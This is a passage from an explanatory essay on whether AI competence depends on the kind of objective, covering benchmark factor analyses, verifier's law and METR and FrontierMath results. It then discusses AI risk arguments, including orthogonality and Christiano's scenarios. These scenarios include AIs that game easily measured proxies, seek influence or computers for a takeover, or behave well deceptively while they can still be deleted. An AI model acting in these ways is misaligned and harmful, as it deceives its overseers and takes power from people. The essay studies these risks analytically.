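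Exact goals vary the most. Making 32 paperclips takes almost no search, but Bostrom notes that an agent with nothing better to do might keep gathering resources to recheck its count, with diminishing benefits. Money can buy the ingredients and a good cook to recreate a dead grandmother's soup, but someone still has to remember how it tasted.

Finding a file whose SHA-512 hash starts with a long run of zero bits takes almost nothing except computers, so nearly all of the work is getting computers, which other goals also require. But each extra zero doubles the number of attempts needed on average, so an agent that can reach 60 zeros would reach only about 70 with a thousand times as many computers.

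## Is the competence of humans and current AI systems tied to kinds of objective?

A general planner needs k times as much effort as a specialist on work that other goals don't share, and no theorem gives a typical value for k. However, people and current AI systems pursue a wide range of objectives, and researchers have measured how their performance varies across them.

### One factor in people and in machines

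In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence explains performance on all of them. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many sets of tests and cultures. One weighted sum of the scores typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores.

This doesn't prove that a single ability exists. Suppose the mind has 100 unrelated small skills, and each test uses 50 of them, picked at random. Any two tests then share about 25 skills, so their scores have a correlation of about 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. With ten such tests, one weighted sum of the scores accounts for about 55% of their variance, even though probably no skill is used in all ten. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this kind of objection to Spearman in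 1916.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research institute Epoch AI, applies a similar calculation to AI models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. One weighted sum of the scores captured about half of the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it, from science questions to computer programming. A second weighted sum barely stood out from chance. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom five were all OpenAI models. The remaining sums looked like noise.

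Other analyses give different figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, and takes this partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilic found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that aren't varied enough.

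Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. These correlations are higher than they would be among models of the same age. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, much as older pupils in a school both have bigger feet and spell better than younger ones. Its factor calculation also filled in missing scores from the most similar models, which may have made the data look more one-dimensional.

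Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor in benchmark scores. One is that there may be a single underlying ability, so a developer who improves it improves everything. The other is that there may be many unrelated abilities, and developers invest in all of them because customers want models that can do everything. The scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI treats the Claude factor as slight evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models hadn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

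### What the correlations leave out

Correlations between test scores depend on how systems compare with each other, not on how good any of them is. Suppose three systems score 60%, 70% and 80% on a programming test, and 1%, 2% and 3% on a test of running a small shop. The scores correlate perfectly, yet all three systems run the shop very badly. A single planner could therefore fall far short of the best specialists on some goals without weakening the common factor.

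The correlations also cover only the tests that people chose. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes the common factor as a propensity to get high scores across benchmarks, which may be a distorted reflection of capability. The same caution applies to tests of people, whom LeCun considers highly specialised. If all the tests draw on what schools teach, the scores are weak evidence of how well someone can track an animal through a forest.

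Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models haven't trained on and checking whether scores on it follow the common factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which benchmarks would qualify. The planning problems with disguised names were a rough attempt at this kind of test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly worse on them.

### Objectives that are cheap to check

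Nearly all popular benchmarks also have answers that are quick to mark. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), argues that this matters a great deal. Wei, who helped create OpenAI's reasoning model o1, proposes "verifier's law": the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He lists five properties that help:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
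- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can be checked at once.
- The check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

Reinforcement learning can make many useful adjustments to a neural network when checks are fast and accurate. A sudoku solution takes seconds to check. Wei contrasts this with a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but would take years to test. People can make checking easier by preparing, for example, an answer key for a mathematics competition or tests for a program.

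Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to check and AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular, so this record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. Easy checking also isn't enough by itself. The factoring vault checks a key instantly and perfectly, but it refuses every wrong key in the same way, so practice wouldn't teach an AI to open it. The vault lacks the last of Wei's five properties, and his law covers only tasks that are possible to solve.

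Later work tests parts of the idea. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that language models check answers more accurately on the kinds of task they solve more accurately. This doesn't show that easy checking makes training faster, because some tasks may be easier both to solve and to check. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a more direct experiment, in which checkers of varying reliability chose among candidate versions of an AI agent. Weaker checkers tended to choose worse candidates, but the experiment used only 20 test tasks, and the paper estimates that confirming the trend would take about 220.

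*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no checker can be perfect for tasks where the request doesn't determine the right answer. If two people send the same request for "a good birthday present for my sister", an answer that suits one sister may not suit the other, so a checker that sees only the request and the answer must sometimes be wrong. It could still be right often enough to be useful for training.

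Other objectives are hard to check only because nobody has built a checker. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes checkers for tasks automatically. Its verdicts agreed with the official ones better than those of seven simpler systems on four benchmarks. On one of these, Terminal-Bench, the generated checkers mainly erred by rejecting correct solutions, while the official ones more often accepted wrong solutions. The paper leaves for future work whether training with such checkers improves an AI. It measured agreement on tasks that already had official checkers, so the results are weaker evidence about tasks for which people can't write one. As Keles points out, what a machine check establishes depends on which facts a person chose to check.

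### Research-level mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems with definite answers that a computer can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. The table gives the best score when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025 and some later scores.

| Model | Problem set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
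| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Corrected | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Corrected | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Corrected | 97.6% |

The last three figures come from OpenAI's own comparison, which Vellum, a software company, reproduces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the top score to 98% and says the model "saturates" the tier.

Some of the rise comes from the correction. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's account of the change, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed twelve, about 42% of the collection in total. Scores rose across the board, which suggests that the old answer keys had marked correct answers wrong. If the answer keys for the same share of Tier 4 problems had been wrong, and the best model in July 2025 had solved those problems as often as the others, its true score would have been about 9% instead of 5%.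 So flawed problems explain only a small part of the increase.

Another worry is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that OpenAI had 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved in two runs were among those held back, so access to the answers doesn't account for that result, nor does it explain the high scores of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's earlier models were relatively weak at advanced mathematics, so the later scores show that such a weakness can be overcome, but not whether Anthropic did so through general improvement or special training.

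### Research without an answer key

Much research has no known correct answer to grade against. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect changes in tabular data that could make a model's predictions from it unreliable. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results, acting as conference reviewers.

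Both authors rejected the papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. Nearly all the surveyed collaborators had expected the agents to fail at the engineering, but the agents did all of it, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing faulty computing set-ups. The authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments and settled for negative results that the evidence didn't support. In the study of tables, the agent tried a few methods without success and concluded that no method of that kind could work.

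Another AI reviewed the agents' drafts over fifteen rounds. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later did. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and they left more than half of their model budget unspent. A second run of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar failures, although it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

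Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The comparison with FrontierMath is uneven because GPT-6 Astra is newer than the models in this experiment.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments,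 while some capabilities continued to improve exponentially.

### Disputes about long tasks

METR estimates the "50% time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimates as about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The second estimate has a wide range of uncertainty, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

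Lee notes that METR's tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to check, unlike much of the work people do. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, makes the same criticism more sharply, drawing on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. METR acknowledges that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgments. METR's November update, which added longer and more open-ended tasks, partly addresses this criticism.

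The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

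In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam checks benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete against data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that the estimates are many times longer than the tasks AI completes 80% of the time at these companies, and that the gap is growing. This is his own reading of company data, and real work differs from benchmarks in other ways besides being hard to check.

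Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR report with an estimate in the other direction, that AI development at Anthropic is now very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. This estimate has a similar limitation, because METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence.

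### Other explanations for the unevenness

Differences in training data could produce a similar pattern. *Asymmetry of Verification*, a post by the investment firm Founder Collective about a talk by Wei, repeats his example of a system that is superhuman at competition mathematics but struggles to translate Tlingit, an Indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada. Under Wei's law, the system struggles because translations are hard to check. But very little text exists in Tlingit, so a system might do badly even if checking were easy. One could separate the two explanations by comparing how well a system translates languages with similar amounts of text, only some of which have a large set of checked translations.

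Task length is a weaker explanation. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI works for weeks at a time to rebuild real programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long. The best model had scored 56% by July 2026. Length may explain some of the shortfall, but the score suggests that length alone doesn't make a six-day project impossible for AI.

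Missing context surely explains some failures in ordinary workplaces, where tasks depend on other people and goals change. It explains less of the result for the two research questions, because the AI reviewers had told the agents about many of the main problems.

Novelty may matter as much as ease of checking. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people must handle whatever part of a task is new to the AI. In this model, easy checking reduces human effort, but the effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task. This result follows from the model's assumptions and hasn't been established by measurement.

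One real case, the NanoGPT speedrun, suggests that easy checking isn't enough. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, so results are checked by timing the training. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain, so $10,000 of human work would yield about 4%. The record was already highly optimised, and most of the easy improvements had presumably been made.

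### Hard to train for or hard to pursue

Competence could be tied to checkable objectives in two ways. An objective that is hard to check might be hard to train for, because developers can't score enough attempts at it. Or it might be hard to pursue, even for an agent that has become capable by training on other objectives.

Training an AI to find the school curriculum that makes people happiest at sixty is hard, but it might become good at designing curricula by practising on related problems with known answers. Kim draws a similar distinction between problems whose solutions can be checked and problems for which only related problems have known answers. If Epoch AI's first explanation is right and there is one underlying ability, training on checkable problems should help with everything else. If the second is right, each new ability has to be trained separately.

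People show that the first kind of tie needn't lead to the second. Evolution never rewarded anyone for writing papers about AI personas, yet the original researchers did the work that the agents couldn't. They had years of training and feedback from other researchers, but that feedback was much slower and less reliable than a program that marks answers.

The evidence for current AI systems is mixed. When Kirgis and colleagues first ran the two research projects without letting the model reason at length, the literature reviews and writing were much worse. Developers train models to reason partly on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, so some of that skill seems to carry over to open-ended work. But the failures of judgment remained even when the model reasoned at length.

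Developers may be able to train that judgment too if AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, because the reviewers' verdicts could serve as the check that open-ended research lacks. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't confirm it. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

An objective that is easy to check may depend on decisions that are hard to check. Anyone can count the paperclips a company has made by the end of a decade. But the effects of choosing to spend the second year on research rather than on a new factory may take years to appear, and no one can tell from the final count how much that choice contributed.

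## Which objectives does the AI risk argument need an agent to pursue well?

Current AI systems seem to do best at objectives that are easy to check. Whether this makes AI more or less dangerous depends on which objectives matter to the argument for AI risk. Roughly, the argument is that a very capable AI might have goals that conflict with ours and gain enough power to pursue them against our will.

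### How much generality the warning uses

Someone making this argument could assume that capable AI can pursue any of the following:

- **Every goal**, including contradictory ones and ones that no computer could achieve.
- **Every tractable goal**, which is roughly what the orthogonality thesis claims.
- **A wide range of goals**, such as most of the things people want.
- **Some harmful goal that training could plausibly produce.**

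The AI risk argument requires only one harmful goal that training could produce and that the agent could pursue well. Suppose a superhuman AI could pursue just three goals, including making a certain company as rich as possible by any means. The orthogonality thesis would be false, but the AI would still be dangerous if training had given it that goal. An AI that could pursue a wide range of goals might be safe if none of them were harmful goals that training could produce.

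The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith sets out a version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers whether it will be possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI with certain properties. One is that it outperforms the best people on "some set of tasks" that bring great power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy and persuasion. Another is that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives. Neither property requires the AI to be able to pursue every objective.

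An AI could be dangerous even if it was bad at achieving its final goal. An AI searching for a proof of a conjecture that has none will never succeed, but it may keep taking over computers to continue the search. The danger would come from its skill at acquiring computers, which is useful for many other goals too. The warning could therefore be correct even if both the single-planner and per-goal readings were false. A commenter on *The Obliqueness Thesis* makes a related point, that people often want things they can't achieve, so a bounded agent's goals needn't be tractable.

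### What a safe and capable AI needs

Arbital gives two reasons why orthogonality matters for policy. People could build a nice AI, but they could also fail, and the AI would not then decide to be nice on its own. For failure to be possible, there only needs to be one harmful goal that a capable AI could have and keep. Success is possible only if a capable AI could have a beneficial goal and that goal is tractable.

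Evidence that AIs can competently pursue only certain kinds of objective isn't reassuring until we know which kinds. If they could competently pursue only beneficial ones, any sufficiently capable AI would be safe, however carelessly people had built it. But if they could competently pursue only harmful ones, no capable AI would be safe.

A safe AI needn't share our long-term goals, so the requirement for success may be weaker than it sounds. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that much of the safety we get from shaping an AI's motives will come from something like rules or virtues. An AI with these would refuse to deceive its users or take over computers, even when doing so would serve its other aims. Such rules only have to lead to safe behaviour in the situations the AI meets, so they needn't closely resemble human ethics.

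The essay acknowledges a standard worry about this approach. An AI that also has long-term aims may look for the permitted strategy closest to a forbidden one. For example, if its rules forbid taking over computers, it might persuade their owners to hand them over.

### Possible, practical or likely?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, distinguishes between goals an AI could have in theory and goals people could give it in practice. If the only practical way to build a superintelligence were to copy the brains of very clever people and let the copies improve themselves, the first superintelligences would probably have fairly human goals. A paperclip maximiser would still be possible in theory, since someone with unlimited computing power could build one.

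*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a similar complaint about how people use the thesis. It distinguishes three claims:

- Intelligent AI won't necessarily be friendly.
- There is a substantial chance that it will be unfriendly.
- Intelligence and motives are almost unrelated, so it will almost certainly be unfriendly.

The essay argues that Bostrom's and Armstrong's papers support only the claim that friendliness isn't guaranteed, but that their wording encourages readers to believe much more. In an informal poll, 14 of 16 people thought the thesis implied no relationship between intelligence and goals, or only an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. Both polls were tiny and, as the essay notes, respondents may have misunderstood the options.

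The warning is closest to the claim of a substantial chance, which requires evidence about how people will build AI. The essay lists ways AI could turn out friendly. For instance, giving AI motives compatible with ours might be about as easy as giving it any others. Most AI would then have such motives, because most developers want it to. It might also be much harder to predict social behaviour without some real sense of social responsibility. The essay doesn't estimate how likely these possibilities are.

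A commenter on Beren's essay describes another way to select for friendly systems. If AI improves slowly, people can delete any system that tries to do something harmful. This assumes the AI isn't deceptive, which is a large assumption, because a system that wanted power and understood what people were looking for would also behave well while they could still delete it.

### When harmful goals are easier to pursue

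In *What failure looks like*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a catastrophe that depends on AI being better at pursuing some objectives than others. An AI can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying different messages and seeing which ones work. It can't learn this way to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly tell whether the help was any good. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the existing gap between how well we pursue easily measured goals and other goals.

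Suppose a city uses an AI to fight crime and scores it by how few crimes people report. Better street lighting would reduce both crime and reports by 10%. A longer, more confusing form for reporting crimes would reduce reports by 30% and leave crime unchanged. An AI that tries both will choose the form. The city can notice this and change the scoring, but an AI that tries millions of policies will find tricks that are harder to notice. Christiano thinks people will eventually need AI to find the fixes too, and that this AI will also pursue something easy to measure.

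He expects this process to be gradual, with no clear moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Others doubt that it would stay gradual. In a comment on *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020), Donald Hobson argues that most easily measured goals lead to something far stranger if an AI pursues them hard enough. An AI told to reduce crime might start with education and cutting lead pollution and end up rewiring people's brains, with no sharp line between these methods.

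Christiano's other scenario involves AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a system would perform well during training, because doing what its developers want is a good way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while only a narrow range would match what its developers intend. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn roughly the right goal before it is clever enough to seek influence effectively.

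**Competing for influence.** In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano considers the assumption that, for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources would have an equivalent strategy that gains them about as much influence.

Suppose people start with 90% of the world's resources and AIs with bad goals have 10%. If both grow at the same rate, people keep their 90%. Even if people lose a third of their resources at the start, they end up with about 86%. But if the AIs' resources grow by 10% a year and people's grow by 5%, the AIs catch up after about 47 years and have 92% after a century. A lasting growth advantage for AIs with bad goals therefore matters much more than a one-time loss for people.

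Such an advantage could exist for several reasons. Simple, checkable goals may be easier to train AI for and easier for groups to coordinate around. An AI that cares only about the distant future could also neglect people's need for food, clean air and some contact with reality.

In the comments, Wei Dai adds that an AI following its users' present wishes will also follow their mistakes, and that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replies that by present wishes he means something like "acquire influence that I can use later", not detailed instructions such as "start a car company". In his proposal, an even smarter AI would judge which resources are worth having, using everything that hostile AIs know about this.

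**Knowledge that people can't get at.** That reply works only if people can get honest judgments from the AI, which Christiano has argued elsewhere may be difficult. Suppose an AI manages a family's savings. It learns to predict the next bank statement accurately because the statement soon shows whether it was right. The family also wants to know whether they really control the money or whether someone else could take it. The AI may have worked this out while making its predictions, but the family can't check its answer. Their feedback will therefore reward an AI that tells them what they find convincing at least as much as one that tells them what it has worked out. An AI with its own goals could use this knowledge for itself, even though the family can't get it to use the knowledge for them.

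Christiano also points out that danger requires only that an AI can pursue some harmful long-term goal, whereas a good future requires that it can pursue a particular good one. Suppose training could produce any of 20 harmful goals, and each has a 10% chance of being one that a capable AI can pursue well. If these chances are independent, there is an 88% chance that the AI can pursue at least one of them well. If the good goal also has a 10% chance, the AI is far less likely to be able to pursue it well than to be able to pursue some harmful goal well. But if the goals are either all tractable or all intractable, both chances are 10%.

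This gap also depends on harmful goals being no harder to pursue than good ones. Gaining power probably takes some judgments that are hard to check, such as whom to trust and which research to fund. An AI that can't make them well would be worse at both taking over the world and improving it. This is a good reason to doubt that systems like those in the research experiment, which gave up too early on promising ideas, could take over on their own. It is a weaker reason to doubt that future systems could, if they have good judgment but people can't get them to use it on people's behalf.

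**Goals that survive self-improvement.** Arbital reports, with some doubt about the exact wording, that Christiano takes seriously the even worse possibility that only some tractable goals can remain stable in powerful AI systems, and that these might not include any human-friendly ones. He doesn't consider this the most likely outcome.

His reason is that an AI retraining parts of itself could easily check whether a new part increased a sensor's reading, but would find it much harder to check whether the part served the welfare of people whom no sensor observes. The goals that survived many rounds of retraining might then all be about sensor readings. Orthogonality would be false, but as Arbital notes, this would be bad news for anyone trying to build a friendly AI.

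### When the ties weaken the argument

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* mentions that people might build AI as bounded services instead of general optimisers, a view prominently advocated by Eric Drexler. One service might translate documents and another design proteins, each stopping when its task is done. Together they could do almost anything people want without any one system having a long-term goal, so much of the argument about a superintelligent agent's goals wouldn't apply.

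This would reduce the risk if people were content with services. But someone who owned the services might want an AI to coordinate them for profit, and that AI would have a goal. It wouldn't need to be good at everything, because it could use the translation service when it needed a translation. A good set of services might make almost any goal easier to pursue, much as money does when other people are willing to sell their skills. Christiano says the problem in his influence-seeking scenario can arise whether the reasoning happens inside one computer or across a whole economy, so it doesn't depend on a single agent either.

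Jessica Taylor argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same. One of her arguments is that a more intelligent agent revises its ideas about what exists. An eighteenth-century chemist might have wanted to release as much phlogiston as possible, believing that this substance escaped from burning things. After learning about oxygen, he would have to decide whether he wanted heat, flames or the consumption of oxygen, and each would lead him to do different things. Taylor doubts that there is a satisfactory general way to translate old goals into new concepts.

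Taylor also uses logical induction, a theoretical method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them as more proofs come in. For statements that can be neither proved nor disproved, these probabilities can settle at very different values, but they also shift before settling as the method makes them more consistent with one another. She takes this as evidence that a bounded reasoner has no neatly separate part that stays fixed while the rest improves, unlike the two-part agent, whose objective stays fixed.

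Taylor guesses that values are 3 degrees away from being fully determined by intelligence, on a scale where 90 degrees would mean independence. A commenter suggests 60 degrees. She admits that it isn't clear what the number would measure, so neither figure is evidence.

Taylor's view counts against the idea that a superintelligence would keep exactly the goal its makers gave it, and she suggests that paperclips become a less natural thing to want as intelligence grows. Her view doesn't imply that a superintelligence would be good. A commenter argues that alignment (making AI pursue what people want) matters as much as ever unless all superintelligences end up with the same values. Taylor disagrees because she thinks people would have less influence over the result and could only pass on a translation of their values. She thinks aligning a superintelligence with existing human values is impossible.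 If she is right, this weakens the case for hoping that AI can be both safe and capable at least as much as it weakens the warning about AI risk.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that keeping a simple goal, such as making paperclips, puts an agent at a disadvantage. The agent has to work out again what counts as a paperclip each time its understanding of physics changes, and it might lose to rivals that pursue power or intelligence directly. But those rivals would have no particular reason to care about people. The essay also grants that a limited system with access to laboratories and money could do enormous damage without ever reflecting on its goal. An agent with a stupid goal might need to win only once if it could then prevent rivals from appearing, though the essay argues that staying in control would require a lot of intelligence.

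The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the orthogonality thesis, the word refers to skill at finding means to an end. In the prediction that AI will surpass us in general, it seems to refer to everything that human intelligence includes, such as the ability to think about whether our ends are worth pursuing. An AI that was intelligent in this fuller sense might give up a pointless goal, but one that was only good at finding means might not become superhuman in general.

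Arbital's answer to definitions of this kind is that an agent able to build a shell of solar collectors around a star is just as powerful whether or not we call it intelligent. That settles the dispute over the word "intelligent", but not whether an AI could become that powerful without also learning to question its goals.

Arbital gives the example of Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that taking it would lead to murders, which he doesn't want. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser would decide against changing its goal to caring about people, because it would predict fewer paperclips. So an agent that can think about its goals won't necessarily give them up, though it may if, like many people, it isn't sure what it wants.

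The tasks in Carlsmith's premise also seem to require less than full human reflection. Persuading people requires a good understanding of what they find morally convincing, but a con artist can understand this without being convinced himself.

### Five goals compared

How these arguments apply depends on the goal. The table compares five goals by whether people can specify them and check the results, whether an agent can pursue them on a large scale, and whether extra resources help.

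| Goal | Specify? | Check? | Pursue at scale? | Helped by resources? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | Almost exactly | Easily | Yes | Yes |
| A company's profit | Fairly well, using accounting rules | Yes, each quarter | Yes | Yes |
| People's reported satisfaction with life | Exactly | Easily | Until everyone gives the top score | Yes, but less after that |
| Human flourishing | Roughly | Partly and slowly | Yes | Yes, if spent well |
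| A file whose hash begins with as many zeros as possible | Exactly | Instantly | Barely | Slightly |

Making as many paperclips as possible is an almost ideal goal for an agent that seeks power, because more factories always mean more paperclips. But training is unlikely to produce this goal, since few people want an AI to pursue it, and even a paperclip company would soon want the AI to stop. The paperclip maximiser illustrates that a capable AI could have a worthless goal, but it isn't evidence about which goals to expect.

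**Profit.** Companies have an obvious reason to train AI to increase their profits, and they can score it using each quarter's accounts. Christiano expects AI that pursues profit to manipulate customers and capture regulators, as well as provide useful products. How dangerous it becomes depends on how far ahead it looks. An AI that cares only about this quarter has little reason to spend years gaining control of a government, since the benefits would come too late. If training on quarterly profits happened to produce an AI that cares about profits over fifty years, it would have a reason to seek that control, and nobody could have checked in advance how well it pursues that goal.

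A government that wanted a happy population might score an AI by reported satisfaction, using a survey in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10. The score is a typical proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what people really want. The AI could raise it by improving people's lives, by persuading them to give higher ratings, or by controlling the survey. Power would help with all three. Once everyone answered 10, the AI could only protect the result, but it might still seek a great deal of power to stop anyone from ending the survey.

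Some proxies may be much easier to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that training might well produce an AI that simply wants high reward, which its developers could easily give it. It suggests that they consider doing so as long as the AI isn't caught behaving dangerously, provided this doesn't make it less useful or risk giving it more ambitious aims. An AI that is content with what it gets has less to gain from a takeover. This plan would help less if the AI wants to be certain of its reward for a million years, because it might not trust the developers to keep providing it.

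**Human flourishing.** If aliens paid us to improve human lives, as they pay for paperclips in Arbital's example, we would know to start by vaccinating children, providing clean water and treating depression. We could check much of the progress within a few years. Flourishing is therefore already partly tractable, and an AI could help a great deal before anyone had to define it fully.

The difficulties come later, when people disagree about what makes a life go well, or when an AI can get people to say they are flourishing more easily than it can help them flourish. An AI that did a fairly good job of helping people flourish would be a wonderful outcome if it had no competition, but even a modest lasting disadvantage against AIs with simpler goals could leave it with a small share of the world's resources.

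An AI trying to find a hash with as many zeros as possible would always fall well short of its goal, because extra computers add so few zeros. It would still have some reason to take over every computer it could find, and could do great harm while achieving almost nothing. Arbital's version, about the hash of the whole universe, leaves an agent even less able to make progress, though the agent might still seek computers to search for an undiscovered weakness in SHA-512.
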